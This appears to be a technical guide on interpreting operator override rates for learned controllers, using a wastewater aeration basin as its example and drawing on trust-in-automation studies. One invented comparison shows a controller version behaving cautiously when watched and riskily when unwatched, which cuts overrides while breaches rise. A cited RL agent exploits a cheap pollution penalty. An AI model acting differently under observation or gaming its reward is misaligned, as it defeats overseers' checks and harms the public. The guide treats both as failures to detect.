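- Faulty instruments: when the oxygen probe fails, even an operator with complete trust in the controller has to take over.

*The dynamics of trust* (2000) describes an experiment in which participants ran a simulated plant and could hand over control of a pump either to automation or to what they thought was another person. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust influenced the decision to hand over more strongly when participants thought they were dealing with automation. According to Lee and See, one possible explanation is that people feel ultimately responsible for what automation does but share responsibility with a colleague.

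Lee and See also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, so the override rate would have been zero as the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

### Experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of the evidence on operators' trust comes from a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. In one version, a pump moves milk from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. Participants try to pasteurise as much milk as possible. They adjust the heater by hand, but can either set the pump rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

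John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments on a plant of this kind with three automatic controllers. Participants rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and chose which controllers to use. In the first experiment, temporary and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. In the second, a time-series model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much participants used the controllers. The model combined trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards manual or automatic control, and carried past values forward.

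The third experiment gave similar results with different faults and showed that the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, participants checked a controller more often when they didn't trust it.

Those percentages are high, but they don't let an engineer infer trust from use. The model needed people's own ratings as inputs, and different ratings can lead to the same behaviour. If use depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence, an operator who rates them at 60 and 40 will use the controller as much as one who rates them at 90 and 70, even though the second operator trusts it far more.

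A fault can also affect override rates after it has been repaired. If a bad probe misleads the aeration basin's controller on Monday and a technician replaces the probe on Tuesday, operators may keep overriding the controller for the rest of the week. Those later overrides reflect Monday's fault, and the controller may be working well by then.

### Why distrust can sustain itself

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe this inertia with a pair of equations. Leaving out random variation, trust T follows the operator's belief B about what the controller can do:

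T_new = (1 − s)·T_old + s·B_new

While the controller is running, the belief moves towards its true capability C:

B_new = B_old + b·(C − B_old)

The constants s and b, both between 0 and 1, set how fast trust and belief change. For many kinds of automation, the second equation applies only while the controller is on. In manual mode, the operator gets no new information about the controller, and the belief drifts back towards its initial value.

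Suppose two operators on the basin start with trust and belief at 50 out of 100, and the controller's true capability is 90. With s at 0.3, b at 0.5 and one update a week, the operator who leaves the controller on reaches a trust of 75 after four weeks, while the one who keeps it off stays at 50. A small initial difference in willingness to try the controller can therefore grow into a large difference in use.

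After an override, neither the second operator nor the learning algorithm can see what would have happened under the rejected proposal. The basin's screen could keep showing proposals during a takeover, so that the operator could at least see what the controller would have done.

In the theory that Gao and Lee extend, a person switches between manual and automatic control only when their preference for one over the other passes a threshold. Trust could therefore decline for weeks without changing the override rate, until the operator suddenly switches the controller off.

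Lee and See report that when automation is unreliable at first, people trust and use it less even after it improves. A basin controller that performs badly in its first month may therefore still have a high override rate a year later, even though it now performs well.

### How distrust spreads

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, used the milk plant to test which faults reduce trust. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and otherwise ran the plant by hand.

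*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review on air traffic management, reports that distrust in one function of a component spread to its other functions. Participants who saw a bad pump display also lost trust in the pump's control system, which was working properly, but not in independent components. The review warns that this spread can lead operators to override good decisions.

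Suppose the basin controller's screen shows an ammonia forecast that is often wrong, but the controller doesn't use it to choose setpoints. Operators may start overriding sound setpoints because of the forecast's errors. The override rate would rise, and retraining the controller wouldn't lower it. The operators would probably still trust a separate controller for the sludge pumps.

### What changed when researchers repeated the experiment

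Muir and Moray also asked which belief best predicted operators' overall trust in the pump. Early on it was faith that the pump would cope with future situations. Later it was dependability, the belief that they could count on the pump to do its job, and finally predictability, the ability to foresee its behaviour from moment to moment.

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation and repeated the experiment twice with students in Japan. In the first replication, participants trained for at least eight sessions, until they scored above 80% in four runs in a row. They then ran nine versions of the plant, four times each. The pump either delivered the requested flow, delivered 10% too much, or varied at random, and its display could be wrong in the same ways. Participants rated their trust after every run.

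| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students, 7 of them in engineering | 6 female and 6 male engineering students |
| Bonus pay | Yes | No | No |
| Best predictor of trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |
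| Time with the pump in automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Average score | 97% | 94% | 87% |

The dependability result is less informative than it looks. Participants rated how far they could count on the pump to do its job, which is almost the same as rating how far they trusted it, so the two ratings were bound to agree closely.

Jieun Lee's participants used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's did. Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since the 1980s, and that her participants found manual control hard and lacked confidence in it. In interviews, they said they expected to score better with the automatic pump. The bonus may also have encouraged Muir and Moray's participants to control the pump themselves if they thought they could do better.

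But the two replications also differed from each other by 37 percentage points, although the same researcher ran both in the same country within a few years. Small samples could explain that gap, but changes in society can't. Jieun Lee excluded three participants from the first replication because their plants crashed, which left nine. Three of the nine always used the automatic pump and three never did, so one person switching from one extreme to the other would have moved the average by 11 points. The 64% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical operator would do, and an average from a plant with six operators has the same problem. The engineer should look at each operator's rate before averaging them.

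Trust and use of automatic control were only weakly related in the first replication. Their correlation across 324 runs was 0.31, so trust alone accounted for about 10% of the variation in use. John Lee's much higher figures are compatible with this result because his model also included self-confidence, individual bias and past values.

The second replication also recorded participants' self-confidence. When they rated it higher than their trust in the pump, they made an average of 45 manual adjustments per run, against 19 when they trusted the pump more. The share of time in automatic differed much less, at 25% against 31%. The number of interventions may therefore reflect an operator's attitude better than time in automatic does, although all 90 of these runs came from the same ten people.

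Some participants in the second replication tried manual control, failed repeatedly, rated their trust very low, and then went back to the automatic pump, so their time in automatic rose while their trust was at its lowest.

Errors in the display also affected trust more clearly than errors in the pump. In the first replication, a randomly wrong display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100, while pump errors had no clear overall effect. Operators may therefore react more to what a screen shows than to how well the controller works, although a pump that always delivered 10% too much produced lower scores than one that varied at random.

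### Rail signallers and operators of advanced controllers

Students in a laboratory have little experience of the plant and little at stake. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 working rail signallers, all with at least five years' experience of a system that sets train routes automatically. A signaller can set a route before the system does, block the system from part of the track, or turn it off. Most interventions are brief and leave the system running, much like changing the setpoint on the basin.

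A researcher watched the signallers during 24 sessions, each from 4:30 to 6 pm, and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. The signallers then rated 19 statements about the system. On average, they spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening, but intervention ranged from 1% to 19%. Signallers at the same workstation differed a lot, even though they handled nearly identical traffic. Even one person's rate isn't stable, since one signaller worked the same workstation on two trouble-free days and intervened far more on one of them.

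Signallers who intervened less than others at the same workstation reported more trust in the system and agreed more strongly that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems, which are always fairly reliable and have well-trained operators.

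The evidence for this is suggestive. The groups differed on seven of the 19 statements, and chance alone would produce about one difference. But the comparison involved only 13 signallers, and people who agree with one favourable statement tend to agree with others. Causation could also go the other way, because signallers who let the system run have more opportunity to learn how it behaves.

The signallers' overall trust in the system was only neutral. Most thought they were better at the job than the system, and they strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption. Yet only one chose not to use it. They seem to have treated it as a useful assistant with known weaknesses. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* reports that air traffic controllers similarly accept a collision warning system's known reliability problems because they understand its limits and see its benefits.

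Operators can also have trouble understanding model predictive controllers. They sometimes switch such a controller to manual because it makes a move they wouldn't have made or can't explain. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed these operators' mental work and designed a decision support system for them. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, argue that many industries need more usable controllers rather than better algorithms.

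Operators find it harder to keep up with how a learning controller behaves, because it can change. Suppose the basin's operators have learned that version 4.2 lowers oxygen after midnight. Version 4.3 starts lowering it at 10 pm, saves more energy and is just as safe. Overrides may rise for a few weeks because the operators' knowledge is out of date. An engineer who took the rise as evidence that version 4.3 was worse might withdraw a better controller, when a short note to each shift about the change could have been enough to bring overrides back down.

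### Four readings of the same rate

To interpret an override rate, the engineer also needs to know how good the controller is.

| | Good controller | Poor controller |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | Warranted reliance | Complacency |
| Many overrides | Unwarranted rejection | Warranted intervention |

A controller can be good in some conditions and poor in others, so the engineer should fill in the table separately for each condition. On the basin, low setpoints are usually safe under normal load but often unsafe under high load. Operators would be right to override often under high load and rarely at other times, but a plant-wide average would not show this difference.

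Even within one condition, a crew can be too trusting and too suspicious at once. Suppose two crews each receive 1,000 proposals, 50 of them unsafe, and each overrides 50. The first crew stops 40 unsafe proposals and 10 sound ones, while the second stops 5 unsafe proposals and 45 sound ones. Both crews overrode 5% of proposals, but the second let 45 unsafe ones through, compared with 10 for the first.

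A survey can help tell such crews apart. It should ask separately about operators' trust in the controller, their understanding of how it works, and their confidence in choosing setpoints by hand. It can also ask when the controller is likely to be wrong. An operator who answers "when the dairy discharges" has good reasons both to rely on it and to override it. One who trusts it completely but can't name a weakness may be complacent. Managers' impressions are a poor substitute for a survey. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describes a survey in which managers expected air traffic controllers to distrust new technology, but more than 60% of the air traffic controllers said they didn't.

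The engineer can also measure how often operators check the controller. Missing a fault doesn't prove complacency, as the same review explains, because even someone who checks at the best possible intervals will miss some faults. It is also rational to check a reliable system less often, so the relevant comparison is with how often the process needs checking. If an unexpected load takes three hours to push the basin's ammonia over the limit and extra air takes an hour to work, an operator who checks at least every two hours can prevent the violation, but one who checks every four hours may be too late.

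How often operators check automation is weaker evidence of trust. Participants in the milk plant checked the automation less when they trusted it, but Balfe and colleagues found no difference in trust between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little. Many of the signallers may have seen watching the screen as part of the job.

Operators may also check less because they have other duties. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks missed failures of highly reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots missed failures too. In another experiment, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved later detection of failures. This is another reason for practice hours on the basin, besides preserving manual skill as Bainbridge wanted.

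The most direct way to judge whether overrides were warranted is to check whether they improved the outcome. The engineer can compare them with similar cases that operators left alone, as long as the log records what the operators knew. If ammonia stays far below the limit on quiet nights without an override, overrides on such nights are probably unwarranted.

Where outcomes are missing, experienced operators from another plant could review a random mix of overridden and accepted proposals without knowing which were which. The mix must include accepted proposals because complacent operators accept proposals they should have overridden. The reviewers may share the crew's mistaken beliefs, so the engineer should check a few of their judgements with supervised trials.

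### When time in automatic becomes a target

Managers who measure time in automatic may set a target for it, and there is a good case for doing so. Controllers need maintenance, and if nobody has to explain the figure, a loop can stay in manual for years after the original fault has gone. An engineer interviewed in Control Global's *The Route to Model Predictive Control Success* credits corporate standards and regular reporting with keeping the benefits of such controllers consistent across sites. He also says people should screen the figures for bad inputs and review them before they reach management.

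A target can also break the cycle in which operators avoid a controller and so never learn that it has improved. In Gao and Lee's equations, an operator who stays in manual cannot come to trust the controller more. A supervised month in automatic would allow that trust to grow, if the controller is good.

The argument against a target for time in automatic is that operators can meet it without any improvement in control. In the invented week of 1,800 eligible steps, the basin's controller was in charge for 1,530, or 85%. A target of 90% requires another 90 steps, which operators could gain by ending each of the 18 overrides five steps, or 25 minutes, earlier. Some overrides last too long and should end sooner, but in a storm ammonia might peak during those 25 minutes. Operators could also clamp the controller tightly instead of switching it off, since clamps don't reduce time in automatic.

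A target for fewer overrides also makes the data less reliable. If operators know that each override counts against their shift, they will step in later and less often, and a missing override will no longer suggest that they accepted the proposal. The learner then treats reluctance to override as approval, and managers who look at the higher acceptance rate make the same mistake. This is most dangerous with a poor controller, where the target encourages operators to be complacent.

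Whether a target for time in automatic helps depends mostly on who has to meet it. The engineers who maintain the basin's controller can raise time in automatic by repairing probes, adding the dairy's schedule to the inputs and removing old clamps. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* advises owners to monitor the instruments and the lower control loops as well as the advanced controller. Operators can do few of these things, and their quickest way to raise time in automatic is to stop overriding. The target should therefore apply to the engineers, together with limits on ammonia, energy use and time at a clamp, and no operator's pay or appraisal should depend on it.

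## Deciding what an override should change, and checking the result

Retraining the controller is often the wrong response to an override. If an air valve sticks, new training data will at best teach the controller to work around the fault. The engineer therefore needs a fixed way of deciding what each override should change.

### Five ends for an override

For every override except practice sessions and planned calibrations, the engineer can ask these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

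1. Was a measurement wrong, or did a valve, a blower or the software fail? Repair it and remove the affected data.
2. Was a limit missing, wrong or out of date? Change the stated constraint, after the person responsible for the process has approved it.
3. Did the controller predict the result correctly but prefer one that the utility doesn't want? Change the reward.
4. Did the controller predict the wrong result, because it lacked an input or examples? Add them to the training data.
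5. Was the proposal sound? Explain it to the operator.

Faulty equipment comes first because a bad probe can make the limits, the reward and the predictions all look wrong. The reward comes before the training data because more data won't correct a wrong price. Croll, Ikuma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization*, trained agents on a simulated wastewater plant. When an agent also controlled sludge removal, it cut operating costs by 11.5%, but the effluent exceeded its limits. The agent had correctly learned that sludge disposal was the largest cost, so it practically stopped removing sludge and paid the simulated charge for pollution, which was probably too low.

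The engineer needs the controller's forecast to tell a wrong reward from a wrong prediction. Suppose the controller proposes 1.1 mg/L of oxygen, the operator enters 2.2, and ammonia reached about 1.9 mg/L in similar cases without an override. If the controller forecast 1.9 mg/L of ammonia for its own proposal, the reward is at fault. If it forecast 0.9, the prediction is at fault. A controller that learns only a value function doesn't forecast ammonia, so the engineer has to run a separate model alongside it.

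The table applies the procedure to six invented overrides of the aeration controller.

| What the operator did | What the engineer found | End |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the setpoint at 1.8 because oxygen kept swinging | Proposals were steady, but the air valve was sticking | Repair the valve |
| Raised 0.9 to 1.3 on a quiet night | Below a certain airflow, sludge settles on the basin floor | Add a minimum airflow |
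| Entered 2.6 under high load | The controller had also proposed 2.6, but an old ceiling held it at 2.0 | Remove the ceiling |
| Raised 1.2 to 1.8 to stay further below the ammonia limit | The forecast was accurate, and the manager wants the wider margin | Raise the price of ammonia near the limit |
| Raised 1.1 to 2.2 after the dairy phoned | The forecast missed the load | Add the dairy's schedule, then train on the event |
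| Raised 1.0 to 1.6 at 10 pm | Ammonia stays low on similar nights at 1.0; the new version lowers oxygen earlier | Explain the change |

The operator would probably have coded the sticking valve as "too slow or unstable", so the engineer has to check the proposals before blaming the controller. One of Croll and colleagues' agents did alternate between very low and very high oxygen setpoints, which would wear out real equipment. That fault would call for changing the reward.

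In the case of the old ceiling, the operator agreed with the controller. An automatic override penalty would have punished the correct proposal.

### What working plants changed

Published accounts rarely describe how operators' feedback changed a controller. The clearest example comes from an advisory system, whose recommendations operators can accept or decline. Operators at a water agency in Woodland and Davis, California, in effect changed the system's objective. They asked for and got a choice between two optimisation targets, one based on turbidity (the cloudiness of the water) and the other on how much water each filter run produces, according to *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, a Wastewater Digest article by two engineers at the consultancy Jacobs.

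Operators at Big West Oil's refinery in Utah kept the flash point of diesel, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, 5 to 10°F above the specification because a distillation tower often flooded and they were concerned about variable measurements. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, reports that the refinery and its supplier Imubit built a reliable real-time estimate of the flash point along with a learned controller. With these in place, the operations team lowered the target step by step, which cut the excess by about 4 to 5°F. The original margin might have looked like a preference, and an engineer who had inferred a reward from the old setpoints would have preserved it.

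ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, used a learned controller to run two distillation-column valves that operators had been adjusting about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how engineers first tested the controller on a simulator and trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the controller ran the valves directly.

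In early 2022 the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Over the following year it used about 40% less steam than manual control. The 35-day result is much stronger evidence than a count of takeovers alone because it also covers product quality, although Yokogawa, which worked on the project, sponsored the article.

Suppliers or consultants wrote, co-wrote or sponsored all three accounts, and no account links a particular override to a particular change. The triage procedure is therefore sensible engineering practice, but not a tested method.

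### How each update changes the next overrides

Operators respond to what the controller proposes, so a new version changes when they override it. Suppose version 4.2 proposes 1.1 mg/L under high load and operators override it in 40 of 50 cases. Version 4.3 proposes 1.8 mg/L, and they override it in 4 of 50. If the engineer pools the records and predicts overrides from load alone, the estimated override rate under high load is 44%, although the rate for version 4.3 is 8%. A controller that uses this estimate to avoid overrides would then add even more air.

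Including the proposed setpoint in the prediction solves only part of the problem, because operators' standards can also change. A crew that has become used to a setpoint of 1.8 may reject 1.4, which it once accepted.

Deleting all the old overrides creates the opposite problem. The recent data contain almost no overrides under high load, because the controller no longer proposes 1.1 there. A learner trained only on those data has little evidence against 1.1 and may propose it again to save energy, and operators would resume overriding it.

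Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, analyse this kind of loop. People correct a model's suggestions, the next model learns to reproduce their corrected decisions, and the cycle repeats. If u is the quality of the model and f(u) the quality of the decisions people make with its help, then

u_next = f(u)

The process stops changing where f(u) = u, but the quality at that point may be poor. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, the first model scores 60, and f(u) = 45 + u/2. Successive models score 75, 82.5 and 86.25, approaching 90. With f(u) = 25 + u/2, they score 55, 52.5 and 51.25, approaching 50. In both cases, the difference in quality between the model's suggestion and the final decision halves with each model. Overrides could therefore become rarer whether the system is improving or getting worse.

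To estimate f, Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 people ten puzzles each, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. People improved on the model's suggestions at many levels of quality, but they sometimes submitted answers worse than the suggestion, even though the two were easy to compare. The estimated process would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. Paying people for better answers had no detectable effect.

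The puzzles have known best answers, which many real decisions lack. On the basin, the electricity meter and laboratory ammonia samples provide an independent check, as long as the engineer judges each version by them and not by how closely it matches the operators. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, makes the related point that success in the standard theory of repeated retraining amounts to making the population highly predictable, which isn't the same as making it better off.

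A successful controller also uses up its supply of corrections. Supervised trials and reviews of randomly chosen proposals can replace some of them.

Records of recovery from trouble are especially scarce. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *RaC* that only 3.68% of the episodes in a large robot dataset included a recovery. They therefore asked people to return the robot to a familiar state before finishing the task, and trained it on both the return and the rest of the task. The basin's engineer should likewise keep every record of operators bringing high ammonia back down, including the steps that used a lot of energy.

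### When to update, and which records to retire

Repairs and urgent limits shouldn't wait for the next version of the controller. The controller should be retrained only when there is enough new evidence to learn from and the engineer has had time to judge the previous update.

In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), which introduced Sirius, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues set the interval between updates by counting corrections. In their tests, a round ended when people had contributed a third as many corrective steps as there were steps in the initial demonstrations. For the basin, a reasonable rule might be to update after 20 new reviewed objections, but no sooner than seven weeks after the previous update. At eight objections a week, the seven-week minimum would determine the date, but at 25 a year, collecting 20 would take almost ten months.

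A major change to the plant should also trigger a review, whatever the count. Imubit describes a refinery controller whose gains slowed after upstream changes altered its feed, so the team retrained it on data from the new feed. A new blower or factory discharging to the sewer could have the same effect on the basin.

Some controllers adapt continuously, as WaterWorld says RLTune does, so they have no obvious before and after versions to compare. The engineer should save dated copies and freeze one for each formal comparison.

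An override record contains two kinds of evidence, which stay useful for different lengths of time. The basin's response to 2.2 mg/L remains useful until the equipment or the sewage changes. The operator's objection to 1.1 mg/L is evidence about that controller version, crew and set of procedures. After a controller update, the engineer can therefore keep the basin's response for training and stop using the objection to predict overrides, unless a check shows that operators still react the same way.

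Age alone is a poor reason to delete data. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 runs in two simulated tasks, which had produced more than 3,000 and 1,600 runs. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training took half as long. Discarding the oldest runs first did not do as well. Age may matter more in a plant, because equipment such as a blower wears out, unlike a simulated robot.

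Tang and Zhi keep all old data and give each round's new corrections a fixed share of the training samples. A few overrides could then dominate training, as they could with HIL-SERL's equal sampling, so the engineer should reduce the share as overrides become rarer.

### Testing an update before and after release

A new version of the controller can fix the cases that prompted it and break others. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) proposes accepting an update only if it corrects failures while preserving earlier successes. On the basin, the engineer could keep a fixed set of 30 past storms and run both versions through them in a simulator. Gao and colleagues treat this kind of validation, release, and activation on a machine as separate steps. A version that passes should likewise first run beside the old one without controlling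 the airflow.

A good simulation result isn't enough for release. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory. In simulation, the operating cost per kilowatt-hour was 18% lower than under the existing rules. In a three-day test on the real network, the cost was about 4% higher than under the rules, and the temperature shortfall was 3.5 K instead of 1.1 K.

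The controller nevertheless ran stably on the real network, so an engineer who checked only whether it stayed in operation would have called the test a success. The test was short and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the exact differences between them are uncertain. Such tests are also uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a review in which fewer than a quarter of studies on learned climate control included a test in a real building.

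For a fairer live comparison, the engineer can run a switchback experiment, which alternates the old and new versions in randomly assigned blocks of time. Short blocks balance weather and load better, but *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) explains that each block must last long enough for the effects of the previous one to fade. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) provides tests for this carryover and for anticipation, when a future assignment affects current results. For example, an operator who knows that the new version starts at midnight might lower ammonia in advance.

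Two-day blocks, excluding the first three hours of each, could work for comparing energy and ammonia on the basin. They would work poorly for comparing override rates, because operators need weeks to get used to a new version.

### When overrides fall and breaches rise

A lower override rate is an improvement only if process results don't get worse, operators are still watching, and the controller hasn't shifted its risky proposals to unmonitored hours. In this invented comparison, each version ran for 12 weeks.

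| | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in control | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| High-load hours | 300 | 300 |
| Share of hours with an operator watching | 60% | 60% |
| Median time between operators' checks in those hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Overrides | 120 | 60 |
| Blower energy | €16,200 | €15,400 |
| Ammonia breaches after watched hours | 3 | 3 |
| Ammonia breaches after unwatched hours | 1 | 9 |
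| High-load proposals below 1.2 mg/L, watched | 20% | 10% |
| High-load proposals below 1.2 mg/L, unwatched | 20% | 45% |

Overrides fell by half and energy costs by 5%, but breaches rose from 4 to 12. At the earlier figures of 50 euros of operator time per override and 750 euros per breach, version 4.3 saved 3,800 euros but its additional breaches cost 6,000 euros, so it was worse even before counting the harm to the river.

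The controller became more cautious when someone was watching and less cautious when nobody was, so operators saw fewer proposals worth overriding. This explains the fall in overrides without assuming that operators trusted the controller more. Both periods had the same number of high-load hours, so heavier loads can't explain the rise, and operators didn't check less often.

The engineer should go back to version 4.2 and then use the tests for takeover avoidance to find out what caused the pattern. A difference as large as 4 against 12 breaches would occur by chance about 8% of the time, according to the exact test used for override counts. This possibility is a reason to keep investigating, but not to leave version 4.3 running while more breaches accumulate.

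If the proposals had stayed the same but operators had checked every four hours instead of every hour and a half, the main problem would be supervision. If high-load hours had doubled, the engineer would have to compare breaches within each load range before blaming the new version.

An update can also improve a controller's average performance and still make the people supervising it less effective. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who has learned that an AI system is reliable for elderly patients. Its developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on those patients. The doctor will be least suspicious where the new errors occur. Each update to the basin's controller should therefore come with a short list of conditions in which the controller does worse than before, even if it does better overall.

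### The review meeting and the outside assessor

Big West and Imubit hold routine check-ins with operations, engineering and management. For the basin, the meeting should include an operator from each shift and a manager who can decide how much to spend on a wider margin. They need:

- every override since the last meeting, with its end and whether anyone has carried out the repair or change
- ammonia, energy, override rates and time at a clamp, separated by load and by watched and unwatched hours
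- a random sample of proposals that operators left alone, with reviewers' judgements
- changes to equipment, staffing, procedures and industrial discharges
- test results for any proposed update, including the cases it made worse, and the version to restore if it fails

Those at the meeting should give each change an owner and a date. Before the new version starts, they should also decide how to measure success and under what conditions to return to the previous version.

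An outside assessor should choose the evidence rather than rely on the supplier's examples. The assessor could pick 20 overrides at random and trace each from the original control-system record to the resulting repair, limit, reward, training data or explanation. The assessor should also check a few accepted proposals from nights when nobody was watching in the same way.

The assessor should also ask for the full version history, including rejected and withdrawn updates, and for laboratory samples that confirm the ammonia readings. Every change to the reward needs a written reason and the name of the person who approved it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* proposes documenting such systems in a Reward Report, which could hold this history.

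Finally, the assessor should watch an operator take control on an ordinary shift and interview operators without their managers present. The operators can explain which overrides they decided not to make, and why.
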